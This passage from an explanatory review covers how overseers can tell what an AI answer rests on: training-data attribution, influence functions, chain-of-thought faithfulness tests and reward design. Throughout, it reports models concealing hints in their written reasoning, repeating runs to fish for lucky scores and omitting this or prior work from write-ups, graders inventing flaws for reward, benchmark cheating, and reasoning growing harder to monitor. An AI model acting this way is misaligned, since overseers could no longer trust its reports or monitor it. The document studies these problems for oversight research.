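Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, partly because many of the methods need the model's probabilities or internal activity, which companies don't reveal for their most advanced models. The tests that plant words or replace facts need only the model's answers, so researchers could run them on any model. The most advanced models might do better or worse than the ones tested so far. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, but the largest was also much better at detecting altered passages and flagging them for the reader.

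*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet, a frontier model, reported a document as written only 67% of the time when the document made a conflicting claim. When Claude reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 10%, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. This suggests that a capable model may judge a source before reporting it, although the study didn't test citations. A false date in a passage could trigger the same suspicion.

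The tests also concern short facts. Abbas and colleagues could use about 70% of the answers in their main set of questions, because those contained a suitable number, but only 16.5% in a set that called for long explanations. A legal argument may depend on how a court reads a whole statute, so researchers can't test it by swapping a single word and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a way to test such arguments, in which a model is asked whether the facts of a human rights case violate one provision and then whether they violate another. A model that answers "no" both times might be ignoring the law or might be right, so the test uses only cases in which exactly one of the two provisions was violated. A model that takes account of the provision must then change its verdict. Mentioning the provision isn't evidence that the model used it, because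 nearly every model repeats it in its first sentence. Passing the test would show that the provision affected the verdict, but the model could still be relying on what it remembered about the provision rather than on any text it was given.

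## What can be known of the basis when no source is cited?

If someone asks a language model without a search tool where Marie Curie was born, it will probably answer "Warsaw" and cite nothing. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a cited passage by editing or removing the passage, but this prompt contains none. The answer comes from parametric memory, which is what the model retained from training, so the model is like a person who remembers a fact but has forgotten their evidence for it. To investigate the basis of the answer, an overseer can search the training data, ask the model, or examine its internal activity.

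### Text that agrees and text that produced the answer

Suppose the overseer searches the training data and finds an encyclopedia page stating that Curie was born in Warsaw. The page supports the answer, and the model may have learned from it. But the data may contain thousands of similar pages, and the model might have given the same answer without this one. To find out whether the page made a difference, someone would have to delete it, retrain the model from scratch and ask the question again.

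Searching for matching text is much easier. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that compares a model's output with trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text. It needs access to that text, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its OLMo models. The search has three steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the output that also appear word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes this fast, as alphabetical order does in a dictionary.
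2. Retrieve the documents that contain those runs.
3. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword searches.

If a model writes a forty-word sentence that appears in only one training document, it almost certainly memorized the sentence from that document. In an answer about Marie Curie, the words "was born in Warsaw" are much weaker evidence of a source, since they also appear on pages about other people. And if the model learned her birthplace from a page in Polish, an English answer won't match that page's wording.

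Small changes of wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower, because each new name broke up a run of matching words.

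### Estimating the effect of removing a text

Retraining a large model once for every document would be impossibly expensive. Data attribution methods instead estimate how the output would change if developers removed a training example or gave it a different weight, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task. The best-known of these methods, influence functions, need only the finished model and its training data. For a training example *z* and a question with its answer *q*, the estimate is

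influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

The gradient *g* lists how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change its error on a text. If two texts have similar gradients, training that reduces the error on one tends to reduce it on the other. The Hessian *H* describes how the model's average error over all its training data curves as the weights change. It corrects for how much further training can move the weights in some directions than in others. A high score predicts that removing *z* would make the model worse at producing *q*.

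The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights, so in practice researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point of lowest error, which is rarely true of language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that the true effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of training, and that looking at examples one at a time can miss the effect of a group.

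The second of these matters a great deal for Curie, because the answer "Warsaw" has far more support than it needs. If a thousand pages give her birthplace, each has almost no influence by this measure, although together they may be the entire basis of the answer. Influence functions make more sense for a stranger's birthday that appears on a single page, because without that page the model would have to guess.

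### Do influence functions find the right texts?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method by removing relevant text and retraining. They used small models in the style of GPT-2 (2019) and trained one on Wikipedia. They tested it on 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together at least ten times in the training data. A fact counted as learned only if the model picked the right answer under three different phrasings. The model had learned about 660 of the facts.

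For each learned fact, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. A second model, trained on what remained, failed on 261 of the 660 facts but still got about 400 right.

This result suggests that searching for text that agrees with an answer may not reveal the answer's basis. For each of those 400 facts, a search of the original data would have found at least ten sentences containing both names, yet a model could learn the fact without them. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences that used a nickname or a pronoun. Models can also work out a fact from related ones, or guess it from what is common, such as guessing that someone with a Polish name was born in Poland. The first model may still have used the deleted sentences.

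The researchers then tried three versions of influence functions on the 261 facts that the second model had lost. At best, 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained both names. On a second collection of training text, the best figure was 35%. K-FAC, one of the more reliable versions, mostly found sentences with only one of the names. Of its results, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on a step in their scoring that gives very short texts extra weight.

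The experiment shows fairly clearly that influence functions are a poor way to find evidence for a claim. It shows less clearly that they misidentify what influenced the model, because a sentence can influence an answer without supporting it. A model may learn to say "Paris" partly by reading the word often. The researchers had also deleted many sentences with only one of the names, so some of the results they scored as misses may have helped the model learn the fact.

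Influence functions did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars," up to 86% of the top ten results had the same construction. For words like "himself" the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search found relevant sentences every time.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the method more directly by deleting the sentences it identified as influential. For 15 points of grammar, they excluded sentences that plainly showed the construction and chose the most influential of the rest. Retraining without these lowered the model's accuracy more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen sentences. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the test took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time, for models trained on many thousands of times less text than an ordinary chatbot.

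Results from larger models are no more encouraging for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Newer methods may improve on this. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards and away from an answer and see which training texts it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential training data an open problem. Different families of methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns against relying on just one.

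### Asking the model

An eyewitness can establish her personal knowledge with her own word, and the other side can then question her about it. One can also ask a language model how it reached an answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. They test whether it is a truthful account by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
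2. Ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

The third step shows that the model used the hint, since adding it changed the answer. The fourth step shows whether the model's explanation of its reasoning mentions that influence.

Turpin and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude then often chose "(A)" on new questions where it was wrong. In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned these influences and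 instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

Those models had little training in writing out long chains of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test with two models that were trained to do so, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint was worded as if the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude disclosed it in 41% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 19%. The reasoning that concealed a hint was longer on average than the reasoning that disclosed it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

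These figures may make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the copying. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is much more informative when the task is too hard to do without one. When they replaced the simple hints with clues that took several steps to decode, the models almost always wrote out the decoding.

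*Lie to Me* (2026) applies hint tests to reasoning models. It also describes an earlier study in which three such models disclosed hints substantially more often than ordinary models did. That earlier study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion of what the user believes, and one set of exam questions. Other researchers have cut the written reasoning short, added a mistake or reworded it to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an overseer can infer little about legal problems from a good result on mathematics problems.

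A model may mention a hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open-weight models. A user who sees only the final answer therefore has less evidence of its basis than a developer who can read both.

None of these tests covers the Marie Curie case. The model can read a planted hint in the prompt while it answers, but it can't do the same with the pages that taught it her birthplace. If someone asks where it learned that she was born in Warsaw, the model can only produce another answer from memory, such as the name of a well-known biography. The biography might be real and might support the claim, but that wouldn't show that the model learned the fact from it. Recalling a birthplace also takes only one step, and by METR's argument, written reasoning is least informative for answers of this kind.

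### Reading the activity inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared what Claude said about its methods with what researchers found inside it. Claude correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers instead found two parallel processes inside the network, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned separately how to add.

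The same research is relevant to the difference between remembering and guessing. Claude seems to have a default process that makes it decline to answer, and activity representing a familiar name switches this process off. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a familiar name while asking about an invented person, Michael Batkin, Claude fairly consistently claimed that he played chess. A monitor for this signal might warn that the model was about to answer without having the information. But the signal represents only that a name is familiar, and a model might recognize Curie's name without knowing her birthday.

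The Jacobian lens is one of the newer tools that try to translate a model's activity directly into words. It measures how small changes in the activity at one layer of the network would affect the model's output, averages this over many pieces of text, and uses the average to turn the activity at that layer into a list of words. For the question about Dallas, "Texas" would ideally appear at a middle layer, before the model has written anything. The average includes some very noisy measurements, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activity into clusters and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the result preliminary.

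Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a similar technique to check written reasoning. They produce a description of the model's internal activity at each word of the chain of thought, then train a classifier to recognize when the written reasoning departs from that description. If this works well enough, a developer could detect a concealed hint without running the question a second time.

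The need for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on research likely to help with safety in the near future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes weaken METR's argument, because fewer tasks now force a model to think in writing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

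A perfect reading of a model's activity could show that the model recalled Curie's birthplace rather than guessing it, and perhaps that it used Poland as an intermediate step. But it couldn't show whether the fact came from an encyclopedia or a joke website, because training adjusts the weights without recording which text caused each adjustment. Finding the original source would still require the training data.

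### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found repeating sequences next to an enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists." Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, that nobody yet knew what the system does.

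Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon objected. Hunt (2026) reports in the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Mestre says he described the system in 2022.

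*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that some biologists also complained that spotting an odd pattern is the easy part and hardly counts as a discovery. Mestre's objection is instead about how Claude found the pattern, assuming it is real. There are at least three possibilities.

| Possible basis | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The agents found the pattern in the DNA databases | Complete records of the 21-hour search |
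| Claude had learned about it from the Copenhagen team's conversations | Records of Claude's training data, or the same search by a model that could not have seen the conversations |
| People at Anthropic steered the agents towards it | The instructions they gave the agents |

Anthropic denied the second, saying that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying, and told CNN it was more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the pattern did come from the databases, but Claude deserves less credit for finding it.

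The similarity between the two findings can't settle whether one was copied from the other. Both groups were studying DNA that was there to be found, so two careful searches could well reach the same result. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence of copying. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to their maps because a rival who did their own survey would never draw them. If Claude's account had repeated an error found only in the Copenhagen team's notes, an independent search would be a very poor explanation.

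The agents' records would help, but they have the same weaknesses as any stated reasoning. Constantin reports that an agent noticed the repeats by eye. A transcript of that moment would make Anthropic's account more credible, but it wouldn't rule out that something in the model's memory led it to look there. Without access to the training data and the instructions, outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account.

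### A test the model had already seen

Anyone who measures AI progress has a similar problem. If a model's training text included a benchmark's questions and answers, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Researchers call this contamination. The answers are still correct, which is enough for someone who only wants answers, but a mathematics test is supposed to predict how a model will do on problems it hasn't seen, and a memorized solution doesn't help predict that. Testers can search the training data for the questions, if they have access to it, or write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls.

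Contamination is especially damaging to a test of originality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which a model must invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published in January 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Two models with no prior exposure to the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

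By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test. It built its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but its write-up mentioned neither SDPO nor any other earlier work. Epoch concluded that Astra's score came mostly from memory.

Several kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. Astra was trained recently enough to have learned from the paper, it showed signs of having memorized the details, and while working it searched the code it had been given for the term "SDPO". No single piece would have been enough. Claude Fable 5.1 also knew of the method and tried to implement it, but it gave up after several failed experiments and submitted something else. The date of its training data alone would have wrongly suggested that its final method came from the paper.

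The write-ups were less informative than the records of the work. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. The write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier methods, even when the models' reasoning showed they had borrowed from them. A reviewer who read only the final documents would have misjudged the quality and origin of the results.

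Dates can rule out a source more reliably than they can show that a model used it. SDPO can't have been the basis of Sol's method, because Sol's training data ended before the paper appeared and the model had no internet access during the test. This conclusion is much firmer than any that influence functions or a model's own account can currently provide, and it requires no access to the model's weights. But this reasoning works only for models trained before the paper appeared, so Epoch will need a newer discovery each time it repeats the test.

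## What does training do to the basis of answers?

Trying to get a lucky result, as Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch's test, makes sense if only the score counts. Developers also use scores to train language models, and a model tends to learn whatever way of answering earns high scores.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, decides how strongly to reinforce each answer by comparing it with the rest of the group:

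advantage = (the answer's score − the average score) / the standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model with a document about Germany answers the same question eight times. Three answers take "Berlin" from the document, three recall it from training, and two are wrong. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training reinforces reading and recalling equally.

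Outcome scoring can still influence the basis of answers. If recall fails more often than reading, then over many questions training will reinforce reading more. But this only happens if the difference shows up in the answers during training. Until drug advice changes, a medical model that recalls it scores as well as one that reads it, and by then training may be over. This may be why Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable improvement in the citations of models trained with rewards for correct answers.

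### A guess or "I don't know"

Outcome scoring does the most obvious damage when the model has no good basis for any answer, because it rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points more than "I don't know". If errors lose one point, the same guess averages 0.6 points less. The two responses average the same score when the penalty is a quarter of a point.

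OpenAI points out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a model under right-or-wrong grading still gains by guessing. Such grading can therefore teach a model with access to documents to answer without using them.

Another remedy is to have the model state how confident it is and score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual point for a right answer, then subtracts a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores −0.45 on average if the model states 90% confidence. If it states 20%, the guess averages 0.04, the highest score possible for that guess. The model still guesses, but the scoring now rewards it for stating low confidence when it does. Damani and colleagues report that their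 method improves both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

Users can infer something about the basis of an answer from the model's stated confidence, since guesses should have low confidence. But if a model is equally confident in a claim from an encyclopedia and one from a joke website, and both are correct, it gets the same score for both.

### Rewarding the steps

A solution to a math problem can be scored on its working as well as its answer (process supervision) or on its final answer alone (outcome supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. One model learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

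The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the first and 22.3% for the second. But among the right answers, 19.8% of the first model's had at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12, which is the right answer.

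The size of this difference is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The first model's rate is 7.9% if an error counts only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if one checker is enough. The second model's rate ranges from 4.8% to 18%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, separate programs that predict whether a solution is correct. One kind, trained only on whether final answers were right, made predictions that matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. A bad step may be easier to spot than a bad answer, since checking the answer requires solving the problem. Using this model as the reward, instead of the answer key, cut the share of right answers reached through wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. A system can also use a reward model to decide when to abstain. In one case, declining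 the least promising 30% of questions reduced wrong answers from 14.1% to 2.7%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried this on harder problems with far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral, and a reward model trained on these labels picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The solution it picked had the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

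These figures show that checking steps helps to find right answers, but not how often the chosen solutions reached a right answer through wrong steps, because Lightman and colleagues graded the solutions by their final answers. The researchers also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show how rewarding steps affects a model's reasoning.

### Better answers from worse reasoning

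Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models on chess because a chess program can check each step. They first taught the models to list candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and name the best. They then rewarded either the quality of the chosen move alone or both its quality and the accuracy of the analysis. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic problems.

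| Training | Best move found | Move matches the model's own estimates | Right answer in arithmetic | Answer matches the model's own working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 21.5% | 97.8% | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| Then rewarding outcomes | 54.1% | 31.2% | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| Then rewarding outcomes and steps | 54.5% | 98.5% | 76.3% | 88.9% |

In chess, a model based on Llama and trained with outcome rewards alone chose a move other than the one it had rated highest nearly 70% of the time, so its estimates can't have been the basis of those choices. A second model's moves also matched its estimates less often after training, but the drop was much smaller, and 72% still matched.

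Rewarding the steps restored the match between the estimates and the chosen move without reducing accuracy. The restored match is weaker evidence about the basis of the answer than the earlier mismatch was, because a model could choose a move first and then write estimates that favor it, just as it can recall "Berlin" and then find a document that agrees.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how likely the model then was to give the same answer it gave after its full reasoning. After a small Qwen model was rewarded for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, its answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them. In 17 of the 40, another model was less able to work out the answer from the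 reasoning alone.

On puzzles where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written steps seem to have been unnecessary. But when Yu and colleagues added their measure of causal importance to the reward, the answers came to depend more on the reasoning and stayed about as accurate. Training can therefore reward a model for using the basis it gives for an answer, at least when that basis is its own reasoning.

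Other evidence is more favorable to outcome rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. Rewarding correct answers improved the models by this standard, even when they had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

The results may differ because the tasks differ. In a hard mathematics problem, a flawed argument rarely produces the right number, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound arguments. A model can solve some puzzles without writing out the steps, and then rewarding right answers does not ensure that any steps it writes show how it reached the answer. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome rewards to improve reasoning more in mathematics than in other areas. Factual questions seem more like the puzzles, because a model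 can often recall the answer in one step.

### Who checks the steps?

A chess program grades steps reliably, but in most subjects the grader is another language model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such graders can be biased and that models can learn to exploit them. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, therefore use the grader only to choose training examples. They keep right answers whose steps received high grades and wrong answers whose steps received low grades, and report that both accuracy and reasoning improved.

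A model that grades answers, like one that produces them, can be right for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching experts' grades. The model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low grade while describing a flaw that wasn't there.

Researchers added a second grader to check whether the flaws alleged by the first grader existed and justified its grade, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's score. The average quality score of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed equally accurate. The improvement may be partly an artifact, because the second grader's scores were used both to set the reward and to measure the result.

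### Rewarding support and rewarding use

Most methods for grounding answers in documents reward a model when the documents support its answer. An early example was GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). It gave a quotation with each answer. A program could check that the quotation was word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer. Training on these judgments greatly improved the evidence GopherCite gave. The reward model also made it possible for GopherCite to decline to answer when its confidence in an answer was low.

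Recent methods apply the same idea in more detail. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives a correct medical answer a much higher reward if evidence backs its claims. *EvidenceRL* (2026) scores consistency with the evidence claim by claim, because a model scored only on the whole answer can stay correct while relying on unsupported reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores each step of searching and reasoning for both its logic and its grounding in the retrieved passages. All of these methods can reward a claim the model recalled as much as one it read, as long as a passage supports it.

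*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a small model a passage from a published paper and rewards it for finding the work cited there. This is outcome scoring with the citation as the outcome, so it doesn't directly reward support or use. The model would get no reward for finding a different work, even one that supported the passage equally well. It might also get the reward by recalling a famous title and searching for it.

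*SelfCite* (2025) does reward use. It removes parts of the text and measures how the probability of the model's statement changes. A good citation should be necessary, so that the statement becomes less likely without the cited passage, and sufficient, so that it stays likely with only that passage:

necessity = log P(statement | all the text) − log P(statement | the text without the cited passage)

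sufficiency = log P(statement | only the cited passage) − log P(statement | all the text)

Adding them gives a simple reward, because the probability with all the text cancels out:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited passage) − log P(statement | the text without the cited passage)

Suppose a passage gives a stranger's birthday. The model might state that date with probability 0.95 given only the passage and 0.003 without it, for a reward of about 5.8. For Germany's capital, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.90, for a reward of only 0.07, because the model can usually answer without the passage. The reward signal is therefore much weaker for facts the model can also produce from memory than for facts it can get only from the passage, even though the former are the most open to post-rationalization.

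*SelfCite* rewards a model for its choice of citations. This teaches the model to report which passages affected its statements, but not to rely on passages more. There is therefore no direct reason to expect the model to answer more accurately or abstain more often.

### What a reward for support can teach

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of their sentences that the supplied passages supported. The easiest way to raise this share is to copy from the passages. On one set of questions, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied. People judging another collection of answers found no support for 12.2% of original sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the difference is not just a product of the automatic checker.

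The table shows how training changed this model. "Expected answers" is the share of the answer key's short answers that appeared in the model's text.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
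| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward for support made the answers better supported but much less useful. With the penalty for drifting, the model copied about as much as it had originally, but its refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model declined most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences were so empty that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

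Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. They also reinforce each sentence separately, so that a copied sentence gets no credit for the good ones around it. In tests of four models on five sets of questions, this typically cut the rate of unsupported original sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as those from the models without this training.

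A long copied sentence, however, almost certainly came from the passage, so its basis isn't faked and it passes the tests for both support and use. For a drug dose, an exact copy may be just what a reader wants. But a sentence can have an excellent basis and still not answer the question.

A separate problem is that a model can still fake support under the new reward. It can recall a fact, put it in its own words and earn full credit because a passage happens to agree. It can also look well supported by retrieving a great deal and attaching many items to each claim in case one fits. *MedAgent-R1* guards against this kind of over-citing.

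### Following a source that is wrong

A model trained to follow its documents will also repeat their mistakes. Abbas and colleagues gave a model a false iPhone date and counted it as having used its source if it repeated that date. This scoring is reasonable for a test, but using it as a reward would train the model to follow any text it is given, including text that someone has planted to mislead it.

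Support rewards carry a similar risk. Pham and colleagues observe that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source. OpenAI notes that later stages of training have reduced some errors models pick up from their training text, such as conspiracy theories. A model rewarded for agreeing with its documents could start repeating those errors whenever the retriever finds a page containing them.

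Whether it should follow its documents depends on how good they are. Suppose a fraction *d* of the documents are right. The model corrects a fraction *a* of the wrong ones from memory and mistakenly overrules a fraction *b* of the right ones. Overruling documents produces more right answers than always following them only if

(1 − *d*)*a* > *db*

If 95% of the documents are right, a model that overrules some of them will be more accurate than one that accepts them all only if it corrects bad documents at more than 19 times the rate at which it rejects good ones. A model that corrected 60% of the bad documents and rejected 4% of the good ones would do slightly worse than one that accepted them all. If only 70% are right, the required ratio falls to about 2.3, and the same model would do much better than one that accepted them all. Always deferring to the documents may therefore suit a hospital's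 own library but be a bad policy on the open web.

A model can also report the conflict, as the largest Qwen model sometimes did by giving both dates and a warning. A reward for agreeing with the document provides no incentive to add that warning. A grader using an answer key with a single date might even mark the reply wrong, although the reply shows the reader what the document contains and why to doubt it.

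## Should oversight score the basis of an answer?

Setting a training reward is only one way an overseer could use information about an answer's basis. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the standard dose of a drug for a patient. The recommendation is right, but the system never opened the patient's record. The overseer could use that information in one of three ways.

| Role of the basis | What happens to the right answer | Similar practice in court |
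|---|---|---|
| Gate | The overseer rejects it, as if it were wrong | An American judge excludes hearsay |
| Weight | It scores less than an answer taken from the record | An English civil judge discounts hearsay |
| Label | It keeps its full score but carries a note that the system didn't open the record | A judge cautions jurors about a type of evidence |

AI developers already use gates when they test models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes scores on BrowseComp, a web search test. After publishing them, Anthropic improved its program for detecting cheating and found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A multi-agent version had 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system got eight right. Its score also fell by 0.24 points,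 from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

A weight suits cases where a poor basis makes an answer less valuable but not worthless. *EvidenceRL* sorts a model's diagnoses into types, one of which is the lucky guess, a correct diagnosis that the evidence cited in the model's reasoning doesn't support. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, a small Llama model made more correct diagnoses, but much of the gain came from lucky guesses. Suppose a model goes from 50 well-supported diagnoses and 10 lucky ones to 50 and 20. Its score rises from 60 to 70 under outcome scoring, but only from 55 to 60 if lucky guesses get half credit. However, there is no particular reason to choose a half over a quarter or nine-tenths.

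Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself. This citation would be a label, leaving the reader to decide whether to accept the answer.

### The case for looking at the basis

The main argument for giving the basis any of these roles has three premises:

1. Overseers often can't check whether an answer is true.
2. A system whose answers have a bad basis may do well now and fail when conditions change.
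3. If a wrong answer has a known source, someone can find the fault and correct it.

Evidence for the first premise includes *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the AI conference AAAI. In the study, 106 British freelancers each considered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then saw an answer from an older GPT-4 model. They knew only that the model was right most of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also got questions, written by the same model, that were meant to help them check its answer.

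The model was right 75% of the time. The participants ended up right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so their research did no better than always agreeing with the model. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and one wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct."

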